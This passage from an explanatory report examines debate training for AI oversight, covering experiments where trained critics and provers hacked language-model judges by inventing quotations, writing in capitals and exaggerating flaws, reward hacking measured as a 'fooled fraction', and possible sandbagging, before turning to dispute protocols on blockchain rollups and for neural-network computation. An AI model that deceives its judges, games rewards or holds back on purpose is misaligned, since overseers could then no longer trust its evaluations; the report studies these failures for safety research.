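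The researchers tried other changes, but none helped. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one made hacking faster, because the judge's preference depended on more than correctness. Making the prover number its steps and keep each one short lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell quickly. Debates against a critic that did not learn were no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the prover, but these last experiments were preliminary.

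### Why critics needed a word limit

After training, a developer who uses this method keeps only the prover's first answer from the debate, so Kenton and colleagues do not require the critic to be honest. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who must make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. A critic that exaggerates is acceptable if the threat of criticism improves the prover's solutions.

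In early experiments, however, the critic wrote longer and longer texts until it won almost every debate, and the prover's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to accept longer critiques. The critic also writes after seeing the solution, while the prover has to write a solution that will withstand any criticism. Once the critic wins regardless of the solution, the prover gets no reward whether its answer is right or wrong, so training no longer favors right answers.

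Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted a penalty for every excess word. The critic could still reason in private without a length limit. All three limits kept training stable, although critics with 150 words became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers think debate training with current models produces a critic that hacks the judge unless something restrains it.

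The limit did not make critics fair. Some were told to confirm correct solutions and others to attack every solution, but the two groups ended up behaving the same way. They often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. They pointed out steps the prover had skipped, but also quibbled about how problems were worded, wrote in capitals and claimed to have found catastrophic flaws.

Two further experiments tested whether the critic could have learned more. The researchers froze the prover and rewarded the critic according to the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to label solutions as right or wrong, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

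These results bear on the first claim of the safety case. Kenton and colleagues also paired provers and critics from slightly different stages of training, and found that critics stopped improving about 25% of the way through training and provers about 40% of the way through. This suggests that training had settled, but does not establish that the players had reached a global equilibrium. The model could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than its critiques conveyed, so a more effective critic may have been possible. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model was holding back on purpose, but a real safety case would have to rule that out.

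### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

Extra rounds of debate should help most when the judge cannot solve the problem alone. To test this, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning in private and kept its explanations under 50 words. The judge's performance then held up best when the prover could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no debate. With a reply, the prover became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary tests, the reply did not help the normal judge, because its performance was already stable.

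The arguments themselves were less encouraging. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the prover had misread the problem. The prover replied with bold type, capitals and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it had both sides. Kenton and colleagues see this as tentative support for longer debates, but admit that the players did not learn what the researchers had hoped they would.

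They also instructed the prover to give wrong answers. At first it complied, though sometimes clumsily. In one solution, it remarked that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. During training, it came to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a prover without the instruction. With the weakened judge, this also happened when they instructed the critic to mislead. That critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it, but the prover's answers still improved.

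Provers instructed to be dishonest also recovered in the baseline, so the recovery came from training on the judge's rewards and did not require debate. An instruction is also much easier to override than an aim that a model has acquired in training. Training could reinforce the right answers that the prover sometimes gave despite its instructions, but a model that hacked its exploration would never give those answers.

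### Better answers from a hacked judge

A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, gave a more mixed result. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the weaker judge was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The task was again competition mathematics with a prover, a critic and a judge. The prover became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but the judge became worse during training because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Critics had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In debates with two turns each, the critic first called the solution correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the prover could no longer reply.

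The prover improved while its judge deteriorated because the training method reinforces attempts that earn more reward than the average attempt at the same problem. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and a critic later reduces these figures to 20% and 5%. The judge now rejects far more right solutions, but they still earn more on average than wrong ones, so the prover continues to learn, though from a weaker signal. A prover that hacks the judge does more damage, because wrong solutions then earn as much as right ones.

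Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the difficulty of the tasks. Qwen3-30B could already solve and assess most of the problems, and the other researchers had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). A critic that already recognises good solutions has more to gain from becoming more persuasive than from becoming more accurate. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

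The rules may also explain the difference, since the critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and had the last word. But both conditions also applied to the main debates at Google DeepMind, so they cannot explain the difference alone. Critique length may matter more. A limit of 768 tokens allows more than 500 words, whereas critics at Google DeepMind had at most 150. When Kenton and colleagues removed that limit, their critics also came to dominate the debates. The two experiments also differed in models, judges and training methods, and the accuracy figures for Qwen3-30B come from a single series of runs. Settling the question would require experiments that vary one factor at a time.

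It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn. In another experiment that Kenton and colleagues cite, researchers selected the most successful of up to 20 attempts on ten programming problems instead of training the models. Adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the best critiques added little. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that critics that did not learn were of no use. If such critics turn out to be good enough, developers could avoid much of the trouble with critics that hack the judge.

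### Training the prover-estimator game

The experiments described so far used one critique or a short exchange, not the protocols that split a claim into parts. In *When Debate Fails*, a paper from an AAAI summer symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, most of them with 1 billion parameters, to play the prover-estimator game. The prover split each claim, which was an answer to a QuALITY question, into parts, and the estimator gave each part a probability. Larger commercial models ruled on the final parts in place of the human judge.

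Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly to give accurate probabilities, instead of rewarding it with the prover's losses. They penalised it by the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a true part and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25. In line with the theory, they updated the estimator more often than the prover, with estimator updates every round and prover updates every fifth round.

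Neither player learned much. The table sets the results against the conditions of the theory.

| What the theory requires | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its scores fluctuated without lasting improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60% |
| The prover finds and exploits the estimator's mistakes | Its behaviour barely changed, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero |
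| The parts support the original claim | The parts often had little to do with it |
| Rulings on the final parts are reliable | The rulings were noisy, so rewards depended only weakly on correctness |

These failures reinforced each other. Parts unrelated to the original claim are hard to rule on, the estimator learns little from unreliable rulings, and an inaccurate estimator gives the prover almost random rewards. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

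Guan and Hou interpret this as a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, not merely a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. Their abstract describes agents that settle on strategies for exploiting the estimator, but the prover's behaviour barely changed, so it had not settled on a new strategy. They built no tests with hidden faults, so the experiment provides no evidence about obfuscated arguments, which the protocol was designed to handle.

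It illustrates how much the first claim of the safety case leaves to be settled in practice. Guan and Hou suggest making the rulings reliable first, restricting the prover to a few types of claim, and training the estimator separately before it plays the prover.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

When a single judge supplies the reward, reward hacking may depend on how good the judge is or on how much better it is than the model it supervises. Kenton and colleagues write that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. If so, developers would need better judges for every new generation of models, whereas a good judge would remain useful for longer if only its own quality mattered.

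Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations in a study without critics. He trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics and paired them with judges of different sizes and families, which made 12 combinations. He measured hacking by the fooled fraction

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and F₀ is that share before training. If a judge first accepts 26.5% of wrong answers and later 86%, then h is 0.81.

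The table gives the results for the smaller model, which solved 33% of new problems before training. The second column shows how often the judge, before training, scored a right answer higher than a wrong one.

| Judge | Right answer scored higher | Fooled fraction late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74% | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 76% | 0.99 | 2% |
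| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 76% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 83% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89% | 0.37 | 33% |

Better judges tended to be fooled less. Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between the judge's initial quality and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Judge size predicted the fooled fraction well only within a model family, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

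One comparison is evidence against the importance of the judge's lead. The 3-billion Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion Qwen judge had over the 1.5-billion one, yet its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion judge. But with only 12 combinations, Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. The study therefore hardly covers the situation at Google DeepMind, where the judge fell behind.

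Training on a judge's verdicts did not detectably improve accuracy on new problems in any combination. The larger model gained 5.4 points when the answer key supplied the reward, so its failure to improve in the other runs was due to the judges' verdicts. The smaller model made no measurable gain even with the answer key. According to the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran all the computations and drafted the text under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the figures and the sample answers.

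The fooled judges had accepted fluent solutions that contained a mistake, not impersonations or strange strings of characters. In one solution, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it. A critic could have pointed out the error in one line, but none of the runs had a critic.

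### Checking the criticism

A critic that is rewarded for getting solutions rejected has no incentive to accept correct ones. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes large-scale training that requires criticism to be accurate. One model, the verifier, looks for faults in a mathematical proof, and a further check, called meta-verification, examines whether the reported faults are real. Without this check, a verifier could reach the right verdict on a bad proof while citing faults that do not exist.

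Suppose 20 of 100 proofs are faulty, and the verifier objects to 18 of them and to 16 of the correct ones. Only 53% of its objections are justified. If meta-verification dismisses 80% of the unjustified objections and 10% of the justified ones, about 84% of the remaining objections are justified. Meta-verification mainly protects correct proofs. It does not catch the two faulty proofs that the verifier missed, and it lets through nearly two more.

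The model that writes the proofs (the prover) learns to look for and correct faults in its own work before submitting it. As its proofs become harder to verify, the developers spend more computing power on verification and use the results as labels to train the next verifier, without human graders. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that the verifier and prover improve each other in turn, and that the resulting model performs strongly on competition problems.

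The arrangement is not a debate, since the parties are not rewarded for opposite outcomes. It removes the critic's incentive to bluff, which caused most of the problems in the other experiments. However, if the verifier and the model that checks it both overlook the same kind of fault, proofs with that fault will be automatically labelled correct, and the next verifier will learn to accept them.

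### Tasks without an answer key

Researchers test debate on mathematics problems because the answers are known, but debate is meant for tasks whose answers nobody can look up. Kenton and colleagues imitated such tasks fairly well by withholding the answer key from training, but they needed the key to find out what was going wrong. Without it, the baseline would have looked like a success, because its reward kept rising. They also used the key to discover that accuracy collapsed when critics wrote at length. A developer training a model to write research plans would have to choose a word limit without seeing its effect on quality, and 150 words may be too few for a serious objection to a plan.

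Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger model in place of the answer key to assess the results of training with smaller models. This would reveal errors that only the weaker judge makes. If both models have the same blind spot, the measurements will look good even when the prover exploits it.

Experiments in mathematics may overstate how well debate would work in other subjects. An objection to a sum is either right or wrong, and a judge can often settle it by redoing the sum. In questions of taste or judgement, a persuasive argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one. However, the experiments also made the judge's task unusually hard by asking it to decide whether the final answer was right, rather than whether the reasoning was. A prover can reach a right answer through a faulty step, so even after the critic exposed one, the judge still had to work out the answer independently.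 This loses part of the advantage of debate, which is that the judge should only have to settle one small point.

The proofs about debate rely on splitting a long argument until a person can judge the part that remains. In the Google DeepMind debates, the solutions were short enough for the judge to read in full, and each debate ended after one critique or one reply. These debates therefore provide evidence that an opponent can slow judge hacking, but not that debate can supervise work too long for the judge to read.

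The human input that the safety case requires has been tested even less, because all the judges in these training runs were language models. UK AISI proposes comparing people's rulings with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, but warns that their accuracy may not carry over to other subjects. There, researchers could check whether rulings look reasonable and whether people show known biases, but they might miss unknown ones.

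## Dispute procedures in use for outsourced computation

Dispute procedures for exact computations are in use mainly on blockchains, where they protect people's deposits. They are practical because a program can rule on the last disputed step, so nobody has to train a debater or rely on a person's judgement. These systems are optimistic, meaning that a result stands unless someone challenges it in time.

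### From claim to penalty

Ethereum is a blockchain on which thousands of computers repeat every step of every program, so computing on it is expensive. A rollup is a cheaper network that runs transactions on its own machines and uses Ethereum to hold its users' deposits and settle disputes. Before Ethereum releases a deposit, it needs to know who owns what on the rollup, but recomputing this would cancel the saving. Anyone who got Ethereum to accept a false state could withdraw other people's money. An optimistic rollup guards against this in five steps:

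1. A prover posts a hash of the rollup's new state on Ethereum, together with a bond, a deposit that the prover loses if a dispute goes against it.
2. A challenge window opens. The transactions are also on Ethereum, so anyone can recompute the state and compare.
3. If nobody objects before the window closes, Ethereum treats the state as correct and lets people withdraw money accordingly.
4. If someone posts a different result, the two sides use bisection to narrow their disagreement to one instruction. A program on Ethereum executes that instruction and rules.
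5. The loser forfeits the bond.

If nobody objects, the judge does no work, but users still have to wait for the challenge window to close. On Arbitrum, one of the largest rollup projects, this takes about a week. According to its documentation, an attacker who could keep challengers' messages off Ethereum for the whole window would win by default. Seven days is the project's estimate of how long anyone could do this before the people who run Ethereum stepped in.

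### Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet

Arbitrum One, Arbitrum's main network, accepted only validators on an approved list until February 2025, when it opened its disputes to everyone (The Block, *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'*, 2025). Anyone can also take part in disputes on OP Mainnet, Optimism's main network. The table compares the two networks' current rules, mostly from L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* and *OP Mainnet*. L2BEAT monitors rollups independently of the companies that build them, although it took a seat on Optimism's Security Council in 2025. ETH is Ethereum's currency.

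| | Arbitrum One | OP Mainnet |
|---|---|---|
| Who may make or challenge a claim | anyone with enough money | anyone with enough money |
| Bond for a claim | 3,600 ETH | 0.08 ETH |
| Further bonds in a dispute | 555 ETH, then 79 ETH | 9.5% more at each move, up to 691 ETH in total |
| Time allowed | 6 days 8 hours, or up to 12 days 17 hours if both sides delay | 3.5 days for each side, plus extensions of up to 10 days |
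| Reward for the winner | 1% of the confiscated bonds, plus costs | the losers' entire bonds |

A dispute on Arbitrum One narrows first to a block of transactions, then to a group of instructions, then to a single instruction. At the start of each stage, both sides commit to all their intermediate states, so neither can invent a midpoint later. OP Mainnet has no such rule, so a party can start with a correct claim and then give a false midpoint. Honest participants therefore also have to watch those who seem to be on their side.

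The high bond on Arbitrum One keeps out frivolous claims but also most individuals. Arbitrum lists this as a drawback, which people can partly overcome by pooling their money. It also estimates that each week of delay costs the network's users about $3.27 million in lost use of their funds. For other networks built with its software, Arbitrum strongly recommends limiting disputes to approved validators, because open participation invites spam and attacks. On networks that follow this advice, at least one of the approved validators must be honest.

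These documents set out rules, bonds and deadlines but do not record past disputes, so they do not show that a challenger has ever defeated a false claim with real money at stake. An absence of disputes would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the bonds deter cheats, that no cheat has tried, or that nobody was checking.

### Who can overrule the procedure

Both networks give a central body the power to intervene. Any nine of the 12 elected members of Arbitrum's Security Council can change the network's programs immediately. L2BEAT records several uses of this power. In October 2025 the council repaired a fault in Stylus, a feature for running programs written in additional languages. In April 2026 it carried out a freeze involving KelpDAO, a crypto finance project, and on 2 October 2026 it stopped people from activating new Stylus programs. An earlier version of L2BEAT's *Arbitrum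 One* also lists a May 2026 emergency repair to the bridge, the program that holds deposits.

On OP Mainnet, the Security Council and the Optimism Foundation can jointly change the programs without notice, and the Foundation can halt withdrawals. A halt ends after three months unless the council extends it. According to the documentation for Base, a network that uses Optimism's software, a party called the Guardian can also cancel the result of a finished dispute before anyone withdraws money based on it, and can change which kind of dispute counts. According to L2BEAT, the fallback on OP Mainnet since September 2026 has been a procedure with one approved prover and no challenger.

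These powers exist mainly because the judge is a program and may contain mistakes. Optimism's *Fault Proofs Mainnet Security* explains that its safeguards generally address the possibility that a dispute ends with the wrong result. Before Arbitrum's procedure went live, Code4rena's *Arbitrum BoLD Findings & Analysis Report* (2024) described a flaw in the procedure's clocks. A claim wins once it has gone unopposed for long enough, and a false claim could be credited with time that an honest one had built up. The procedure could therefore have confirmed a false state even though an honest party was taking part.

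Repairs and new features also keep changing the code. L2BEAT counts six critical changes a year on Arbitrum One and seven on OP Mainnet. It also reports that more than half of all recorded thefts that exploited programming errors involved code less than two months old.

*AIP*, the governance proposal for Arbitrum's procedure, gives the council two days after each dispute to intervene if the judge, the program that executes the last instruction, has a severe fault. Arbitrum has since added an automatic alarm that lets anyone pause the network by showing that the judge accepts two contradictory results for the same instruction. The alarm would not go off if the judge accepted only the wrong result.

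L2BEAT rates both networks Stage 1 because users could still get their money out if the operators turned malicious and the council disappeared. If the council itself turned malicious, Arbitrum's token holders could vote to replace it, but the decision would take effect only after about 17 days, and the council could block it in that time. Competition between provers and challengers therefore protects users from a dishonest prover, but users still have to trust the council, which can replace the contract that decides disputes.

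### Why check an honest prover?

Challengers are also supposed to check provers' work, but the less often provers cheat, the less challengers gain from checking. If all challengers stop checking, provers can gain by cheating. This problem is often called the verifier's dilemma.

Suppose checking a claim costs 1 and a challenger who catches a false claim receives 100. If the prover cheats with probability p, the challenger earns 100p − 1 on average by checking and nothing by not checking. Checking is therefore profitable only when p is above 1%.

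Suppose also that the prover gains 10 from a false claim if nobody catches it and loses a bond of 90 if someone does. If the challenger checks with probability q, cheating pays 10(1 − q) − 90q on average, which is 10 − 100q. Honesty pays nothing extra, so the prover does better by cheating if q is below 10% and by being honest if q is above it.

In the only equilibrium, both sides are exactly at these thresholds. The prover cheats 1% of the time and the challenger checks 10% of the time, so 0.9% of all claims are false and go undetected. In general, with a checking cost c, a reward R, a gain g and a bond B,

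p = c / R  and  q = g / (g + B)

The formula for how often the prover cheats does not include the bond. If the bond rises from 90 to 990 and the reward stays at 100, the prover still cheats 1% of the time. The challenger responds to the larger bond by checking 1% of the time instead of 10%, so undetected false claims rise slightly, to 0.99%. A larger bond reduces cheating only if it also increases the challenger's reward. If the reward rises from 100 to 1,100 as well, cheating falls to about 0.09%.

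Adding challengers does not help either. Suppose there are ten, and the reward goes to one chosen at random from those who catch a false claim. In equilibrium, each checks about 1% of the time, so the chance that at least one checks is still 10%. The prover cheats slightly more often than before, about 1.05% of the time, because challengers sometimes compete for the reward.

By the formula, cheating is least frequent when the challenger receives the whole bond, as on OP Mainnet. But a cheat can then challenge the false claim under a second name and win the bond back, so, as L2BEAT points out, false identities can play against each other at no cost. Arbitrum's reward of 1% avoids this, because the cheat would still lose 99% of the bond. However, the formula implies that cheating is then 100 times as frequent as with a full reward. Arbitrum's bond is 3,600 ETH, so 1% is still 36 ETH, compared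 with 0.08 ETH for an unopposed false claim on OP Mainnet.

The model leaves out other reasons to check. People with large deposits on a rollup could lose them, and a business that runs the rollup's software for its own purposes computes the correct state anyway. These reasons are weaker for someone who rents a computer for a single task. *Outsourcing Computation* criticizes TrueBit, an earlier scheme with bonds and challenges, on the grounds that in equilibrium its agents should skip the work and report randomly with a small probability.

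That paper's design has two agents run the same program, so the comparison happens every time. This doubles the work, although the buyer can avoid most of the extra cost by giving most programs to only one agent. The proof assumes the agents cannot make binding agreements with each other. A blockchain weakens this assumption because the agents could use a program on it to enforce a promise to collude.

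Another solution is to pay for some checks in advance, whether or not they find anything. *TAO* proposes random audits funded by user fees. Because the audit rate is fixed, raising the penalty no longer reduces checking, so a larger penalty does deter cheating. If auditors and challengers together examine 5% of results and almost never miss a false one, the penalty must be just over 20 times what the prover saves by cheating to deter it.

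### Many false claims at once

If every false claim requires a separate dispute, an attacker with many identities can also exhaust an honest party by forcing it into a dispute with each one. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* addresses this problem with a procedure in which the honest party's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of dishonest parties.

Suppose an attacker uses many identities to file 1,023 different false claims against one true claim. If each dispute takes a week, defeating them one after another would take the honest party almost 20 years. In a knockout tournament, claims are paired and each round eliminates half of them, so the true claim wins after ten disputes in ten weeks. The attacker's claims eliminate each other because they differ. Identical claims would count as one and take only one dispute to defeat.

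Arbitrum One limits the delay by running all disputes at the same time and accepting a claim once it has gone unopposed for a total of 6 days and 8 hours. The longest delay is therefore about 12.7 days, however many rival claims there are. But the honest side may have to put up money in many disputes at once, and L2BEAT warns that an attacker who exhausted the honest side's funds could steal users' deposits. The one-honest-party assumption therefore requires that party to have enough money to keep up with the disputes. The high bond for each claim also protects the network, since filing 1,000 rival claims would cost an attacker 3.6 million ETH.

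On OP Mainnet, 1,000 false claims would require only 80 ETH at the start. The damage is smaller in one respect, because claims are independent and users can withdraw money on the basis of a later claim if a dispute delays an earlier one. But L2BEAT warns that attackers could exhaust the honest side's resources there too.

### Repeating a neural network's calculations

Both rollups run programs in which every step has one correct result, but a neural network's results differ slightly depending on the chip that computes them. *Verde* removes these differences, while *TAO* tolerates them. Both have working prototypes.

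In *Verde*, at least two companies (the trainers) train the same model from the same data, and a judge settles any disagreement as follows:

1. Each trainer sends a hash of the finished model.
2. If these hashes differ, each trainer sends hashes of the states it saved along the way. The judge finds the first difference, and the trainers repeat that part of the training and save more states. This continues until they disagree about a single training step.
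3. The trainers send a hash for each operation in that step, covering its inputs and outputs, and the judge finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there, the judge consults the client's specification. If they disagree about an input, the judge traces it back to a state or operation on which they agreed. Only if they disagree about the output does the judge perform the operation.

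The trainers cannot change their claims between the second and third steps, because the hash of each state is built from the hashes of the operations that produced it. If they save 20 states at each level, they have to repeat less than 6% of the training. Saving 100 reduces this to about 1% but requires several terabytes of storage for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Most of the extra computation is needed even without a dispute. To get identical results, the trainers must use RepOps, which fixes the order of additions and so leaves some of a chip's capacity unused. In *Verde*'s tests, this increased computing time by 58% to 374%, depending on the model, the task and the chip. For training a model with 1 billion parameters, the increase was 67% on one chip and 374% on another, so two trainers together would need 3.3 to 9.5 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. Cryptographic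 proofs of correctness, the main alternative, require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the task itself.

The *Verde* prototype works with only one number format and one graphics chip per trainer. Companies train large models on thousands of chips, so the prototype does not yet cover the training runs most worth checking.

*TAO* lets every provider use its normal software. It checks the running of a finished model, although its developers suggest ways to extend it to training:

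1. The model's owner publishes hashes of the model and a limit on the acceptable error for each operation, based on measurements on four types of chip.
2. A provider runs the model and posts a hash of the result with a bond. The result becomes final unless someone challenges it in time.
3. A challenger runs the model too. If the results differ by more than the limits allow, the provider divides the calculation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part that exceeds them. They repeat this until one operation is left.
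4. The judge compares the error in that operation with the largest error that the rules of computer arithmetic permit. If the error is below that maximum but above the measured limit, a committee repeats the operation and decides by majority vote.

The committee matters because, for language models, the measured limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical maximum. With the theoretical maximum alone, up to 2.4% of attempts to change the output of an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded. None succeeded under the measured limits, and no honest provider exceeded them. But in close cases, the measured limits require most of the committee to be honest, in addition to one honest challenger.

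| | *Verde* | *TAO* |
|---|---|---|
| Results that count as equal | identical ones | those within a limit for each operation |
| Who must be honest | one trainer | a challenger, and in close cases most of the committee |
| Extra computing time without a dispute | 58% to 374% for each trainer, with at least two trainers | 0.3% for the provider, plus the cost of any checks |
| Extra work in a dispute | about 1% to 6% of the training | 0.39 to 1.24 runs of the model for the challenger |

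*TAO*'s 0.3% does not cover all the work of verification, because a challenger has to run the whole model to find out whether there is anything to dispute. This brings back the verifier's dilemma. The fees are modest by comparison. On a test version of Ethereum, a dispute used about 2 million gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation), roughly as much as 100 simple payments.

When two words are almost equally likely, a small, permitted error may decide which one the model writes, and everything after it may then differ. *TAO* proposes publishing a rule for such near-ties in advance. It also needs new measurements whenever providers adopt new chips or software, because honest results might otherwise exceed the old error limits.

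### Answers that vary from run to run

Many AI workflows cannot be reproduced exactly because they call language models whose output is partly random and search tools whose results change over time. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI*, tested whether a challenger can still check a result by repeating the work and comparing the meaning of the answers.

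In his scheme, a computer that completes one stage of a workflow publishes hashes of its input, its output, and the rule for comparing answers. A challenger repeats the stage several times and measures the distance between the published answer and each new one, where answers that mean the same have a distance of 0. The published answer passes if the median distance is no larger than a threshold.

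A fixed threshold of 0.608 distinguished well between different subjects. It accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But it also accepted most wrong answers on the right subject, 26 of 29 when the challenger repeated the work once and 27 of 29 when the challenger repeated it five times.

More repetitions did not help because the threshold of 0.608 was too high to catch these wrong answers. Honest answers were typically about 0.09 apart, and the wrong answers were typically 0.24 away from them. Repeating the work gives a more precise estimate of that 0.24 distance, but the distance is still well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold for every question would reject honest answers to questions that allow more variation.

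Alimoğlu therefore derived a separate threshold for each case from the differences among the repeated answers. The published answer passes only if its median distance from the repeated answers is at most μ + σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the repeated answers' distances from each other. With five repetitions, this rule rejected 19 of the 29 wrong answers and none of 15 honest ones. The best fixed threshold that accepted all the honest answers rejected nine of the wrong ones.

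The number of repetitions does matter for the new rule, because the challenger needs several answers to estimate how much they normally vary. With three repetitions, the rule rejected three of the 15 honest answers. The test was also so small that, even with five repetitions, the false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%, which would be far too high if each false alarm cost an honest party its bond.

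The scheme has no bonds and could not easily add them, because two challengers who repeat the work get different answers and may reach different verdicts on a borderline case. Nobody has the authority to say which verdict counts. The comparison also measures only how similar answers are, so ten of the 29 wrong answers passed even under the better rule. Alimoğlu calls the work a proof of concept. He ran the whole workflow on one computer and did not build the new rule into the published commitments.

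### Bonds for tasks that need judgement

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes extending bonds and challenges to almost any task, including code review. For example, a programmer would post a bond with a pull request, and anyone who found a defect within the challenge window would win the bond. If the programmer disputed the defect, selected verifiers would rule. Anyone could challenge their ruling before a new set of verifiers, and this would repeat until a ruling went unchallenged. The paper reports no implementation or measurements.

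The proposal rests on the condition

B > F / P

where B is the bond, F the cost of showing that a result is wrong and P the estimated probability that it is wrong. When this holds, a challenger can expect to gain more than the challenge costs. Shi and Joo conclude that telling the truth is then the only rational choice. But if everybody tells the truth, P is zero and no bond is large enough. As in the verifier's dilemma, the condition can at best keep the error rate near F / B. Shi and Joo also use P for the probability that someone will challenge a wrong result, which is a different quantity and may be much lower. They do recognise that challengers may ignore tasks in which errors seem unlikely, and suggest paying some people to investigate regardless of what they find.

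The bond would also have to be very large for work that is expensive to check. If it costs $10,000 to look for a serious fault in a million-line pull request, and reviewers think there is a 1% chance of finding one, the programmer would have to post more than $1 million.

Honest challengers would face a greater risk than they do on a rollup, where they know the judge will execute the last instruction and get the same result they did. In this proposal, they have to predict what the next set of verifiers will think. If the verifiers all make the same mistake, a challenger who is right could lose at every level. Shi and Joo therefore call for diverse verifiers and would admit only tasks in which errors are practical to demonstrate, which rules out many of the tasks for which people most want such a system.
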